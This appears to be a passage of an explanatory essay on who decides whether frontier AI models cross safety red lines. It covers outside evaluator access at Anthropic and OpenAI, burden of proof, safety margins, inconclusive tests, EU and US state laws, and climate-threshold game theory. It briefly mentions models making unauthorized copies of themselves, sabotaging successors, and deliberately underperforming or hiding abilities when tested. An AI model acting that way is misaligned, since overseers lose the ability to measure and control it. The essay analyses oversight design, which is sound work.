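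Outsiders can't easily check the decision either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave the public few ways to test METR's conclusion.

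Four choices determine how much of the verdict remains with the developer.

### Who runs the test

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The models in the Hugging Face incident were still in development, and a model could start unauthorized copies of itself inside the company, or sabotage its successor, long before any customer used it.

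In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, describes early discussions with Hugging Face, and requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess.

Altman had promised the same kind of access in September, but the program OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower. It brings in METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers), and Transluce and Goodfire, which examine how models work and behave. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read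 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's contract to evaluate OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

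This improves on OpenAI's practice in 2025, when the company reviewed and approved outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Still, Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have to negotiate these terms.

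### Who has to prove what

The same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts depending on who has the burden of proof. The Active Site trial estimated that AI multiplied novices' success rate by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose the law forbids a model that doubles the success rate. Because the range includes 2, the trial could not establish at that confidence level whether the model crosses the line, so the model would be allowed if the regulator had to prove that it does and forbidden if the developer had to prove that it doesn't.

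The range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so neither the regulator nor the developer can prove which side of the limit of 2 the model is on. The developer may therefore release the model if the regulator has to prove that it breaks the limit, but must wait if the developer has to prove that it respects the limit.

If the estimate stayed at 1.42, a trial with roughly 500 participants instead of 153 would bring the top of the range below 2. A developer that bears the burden of proof therefore has a reason to pay for the larger trial. If the regulator bears the burden instead, the developer benefits when the evidence stays weak.

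The Beijing scientists, who put this burden on developers, also wanted researchers to work out how to test for each red line before models came meaningfully close to crossing it. Without a workable test, a developer can't meet the burden, and the rule effectively bans the model regardless of its actual risk.

### How far below the danger point the line sits

A red line should be set below the danger point, because tests can underestimate a model and models keep improving between tests. Suppose uplift becomes unacceptable at a ratio of 3, a test can understate the true ratio by a quarter, and the ratio rises by 20% between tests. A model that scores 1.875 might have a true ratio of 2.5 and reach 3 before the next test, so the line should be no higher than a score of 1.875.

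Google uses a margin of this kind. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the full threshold within months. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone had set the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond. The paper recommends wide margins, set with governments, academics and civil society.

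Margins work badly when progress comes in jumps. In Palisade's replication test, the success rate rose from 16% to 81% between two versions of Claude Opus released three months apart. A warning level at 20% would have given no warning before a model passed 50%. Testing during training would help more here than lowering the line, and a wide margin also stops more harmless models, as skeptics fear.

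### What happens when the result is inconclusive

Inconclusive results are common. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the measurement depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated certain model behavior. In the Anthropic assessment, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

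If a developer can release a model after an unclear test result, it benefits from making the test hard to interpret. But if an unclear result blocks release, an evaluator can stop a model by doing poor work. A rule could instead require a different evaluator to run a second test within, say, 30 days, and allow only limited use of the model in the meantime. If the second result is also unclear, the model would stay off the market.

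The rule also has to limit repeat tests, since a developer that repeats only the tests with alarming results will get dangerous models through more often. The regulator should set the number of attempts in advance and count every result.

### How likely does the danger have to be?

All four choices depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Call the cost of a false alarm F, meaning the loss from stopping a safe model, and the cost of a miss M, meaning the loss from allowing a dangerous one. If the probability of danger is p, the two options have these expected costs:

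- Stopping the model: (1 − p) × F
- Allowing it: p × M

Stopping is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 19, the developer should stop when the probability of danger is above 1/20, or 5%. At exactly 5%, stopping and continuing both have an expected loss of 0.95.

A law can't just order developers to apply this formula. A company that bears all the harm from a false alarm but only 1 of the 19 units of harm from a miss would go ahead until the probability reached 50%. Even if the law set the values for both harms, developers would supply their own probabilities. In the earlier example of two developers with different priors, the skeptic began at 1%, rose to 4.8% after an alarming result, and could still lawfully go ahead.

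The law therefore has to set the costs and decide whose probability estimate counts. It could let a regulator estimate the probability, or it could turn the formula into a rule that every developer must follow when a test gives a certain result.

Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. An alarm is 16 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 16. A clean result divides the odds by 4.75. If the highest acceptable probability of danger is 5%, anyone whose starting estimate is between about 0.33% and 20% should stop after an alarm and go ahead after a clean result. Developers with estimates in that range can therefore accept the same rule even if their estimates differ by a factor of up to about 60.

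With a worse test, which catches 60% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 20% of safe ones, the range shrinks to between 1.7% and 9.5%. Better tests therefore resolve some of the disagreement that developers have failed to resolve by arguing. They can't convince everyone, since a skeptic who starts at 0.1% would still think an alarm was false, and a worried developer who starts at 40% would distrust a clean result.

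A single test also cannot justify a release if the stakes are extreme. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the highest acceptable probability of danger falls to 0.01%. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1% would need three clean results from fully independent tests to get below that limit, and tests of the same model are seldom fully independent.

### Who decides in December 2026?

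The European Commission has the strongest powers over developers' decisions. The Next Web reported in August that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Act sets no numerical limit on uplift or replication, so the Commission would apply a standard.

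New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, starting January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

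| Arrangement | Who decides that a model has met a threshold? | What can outsiders do? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Publish their disagreement, with redactions |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Publish findings within an agreed scope, and explain the limits on their access |
| EU AI Act | The developer at first, but the Commission can reach its own conclusion | Evaluate the model, restrict it or fine the company |
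| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, under the framework it publishes | Fine a company that breaks its duties under the Act |
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | The developer, subject to an annual audit | Examine the developer's conduct independently |

Publishing an outside review puts some pressure on a developer, even if the reviewers have no legal powers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone can now ask Anthropic to explain the difference. But a skeptical company could ignore such a review, or never invite the evaluators in. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programs may achieve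 little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

An annual audit will also come too late for most releases, because a developer can release several major models in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### Training to the test, paid evaluators and old lines

Once a test decides whether a company can sell its model, the company has a strong reason to improve the score without reducing the danger. It could, for example, remove only the dangerous knowledge that the test covers. Some models also make their own scores misleading by deliberately underperforming or hiding their abilities when they detect a test.

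The regulator can publish the skills it will test and the pass mark but keep the exact tasks secret and change them often. Evaluators who can inspect a model's training data and written reasoning are also more likely to notice if someone has prepared it for the test. Neither measure is foolproof, and secret tasks make it harder for a developer to challenge a bad result.

Outside evaluators have interests too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to report a favorable result, but the hired advisers in the valuation experiments favored their clients even when their fee was fixed. An evaluator may also hope for another contract. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying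 Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Industry bodies have the same weakness, since the leading developers provide nearly all of their funding. Skeptics will suspect the opposite bias in nonprofits founded by people who worry about AI. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with the regulator assigning evaluators at random. If a result is disputed, the developer and the regulator could each name one evaluator, and those two could choose a third. The three would decide by majority, since requiring unanimous approval would give the most pessimistic evaluator a veto.

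Fixed lines also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing models with the resources available in a fixed year may become too inflexible. For example, a limit based on the internet of 2023 could one day block models that are no more helpful than the open-weight models already available by then.

Somebody therefore has to revise the line, but a developer should not be able to do so when its own model is about to cross it. The regulator could review each line every year and apply any looser version only to models whose training begins afterward. Under such a rule, Anthropic and OpenAI could still have argued that replication no longer needed its own threshold, but they would have had to persuade the regulator first.

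### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Developers disagree about where the danger point is, and experiments on climate cooperation suggest that such uncertainty can make restraint collapse even among people who agree on the odds. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied groups that would suffer a large loss if their members together did too little to avoid crossing a threshold. When the players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made collective action "virtually assured". Cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain where the threshold was, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

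In an invented example, ten developers can each give up some profit for safety. If they give up too little in total, a catastrophe follows and each loses 15.

| What they know about the total needed | Expected loss to a developer from giving 1 less | Does it pay to give less? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 15 | No |
| Somewhere from 45 to 55 | 1.5 | No |
| Somewhere from 40 to 60 | 0.75 | Yes |

In the first row, each developer gives 5, and any developer that gave 4 would cause the catastrophe to save 1. In the last row, the group would be safe if everyone gave 6. But a developer that gives 1 less raises the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points, so it loses 0.75 and saves 1, while the other nine lose 6.75 between them. Every developer reasons the same way, so they all cut back and the catastrophe happens.

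The example has a sharp boundary between ranges of 10 and 20. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, namely that collective action should succeed when uncertainty is below a dividing line and fail when it is above. The players' behavior strongly supported the prediction. In such experiments, players facing an uncertain threshold also tend to pledge less than they proposed and then contribute less than they pledged.

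Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when a threshold is clear, "nature herself enforces an agreement". He also thinks uncertainty about the threshold would have to be close to zero, which is impossible for the climate (Climate Central). It is surely impossible for AI at present too, since nobody can say what level of uplift or replication would lead to a catastrophe.

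A legal line can give everyone the same target, but crossing it doesn't automatically hurt anyone. For example, the Copenhagen Accord recognized a limit of 2 degrees Celsius on global warming, but agreeing on that limit did not oblige any country to cut its emissions by a particular amount.

An uncertain danger point does not deter developers enough, so the law has to add a penalty. In the last row of the table, a developer gains 0.25 by giving 1 less, so a fine of more than 0.25 would stop it if the fine were sure to be imposed. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be above 0.5. A skeptic who thought the catastrophe 100 times less likely would count the added danger as 0.0075 instead of 0.75, so even a fine sure to be imposed would have to be above 0.99, nearly as much as the developer saves by giving less.

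The climate game fits autonomous replication better than uplift, where one careless developer can be enough to cause a catastrophe. But in both cases, the penalty has to be large compared with the gain from crossing the line. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the Act's main duties cover. The Commission's power to keep a model off the European market could cost a developer far more.

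No court can simply fine a country. The Beijing scientists instead proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on whether an international audit found that its AI laws met global standards. A government that thought the danger was remote would still have a reason to enforce the red line, if enough of its trading partners were willing to shut it out.
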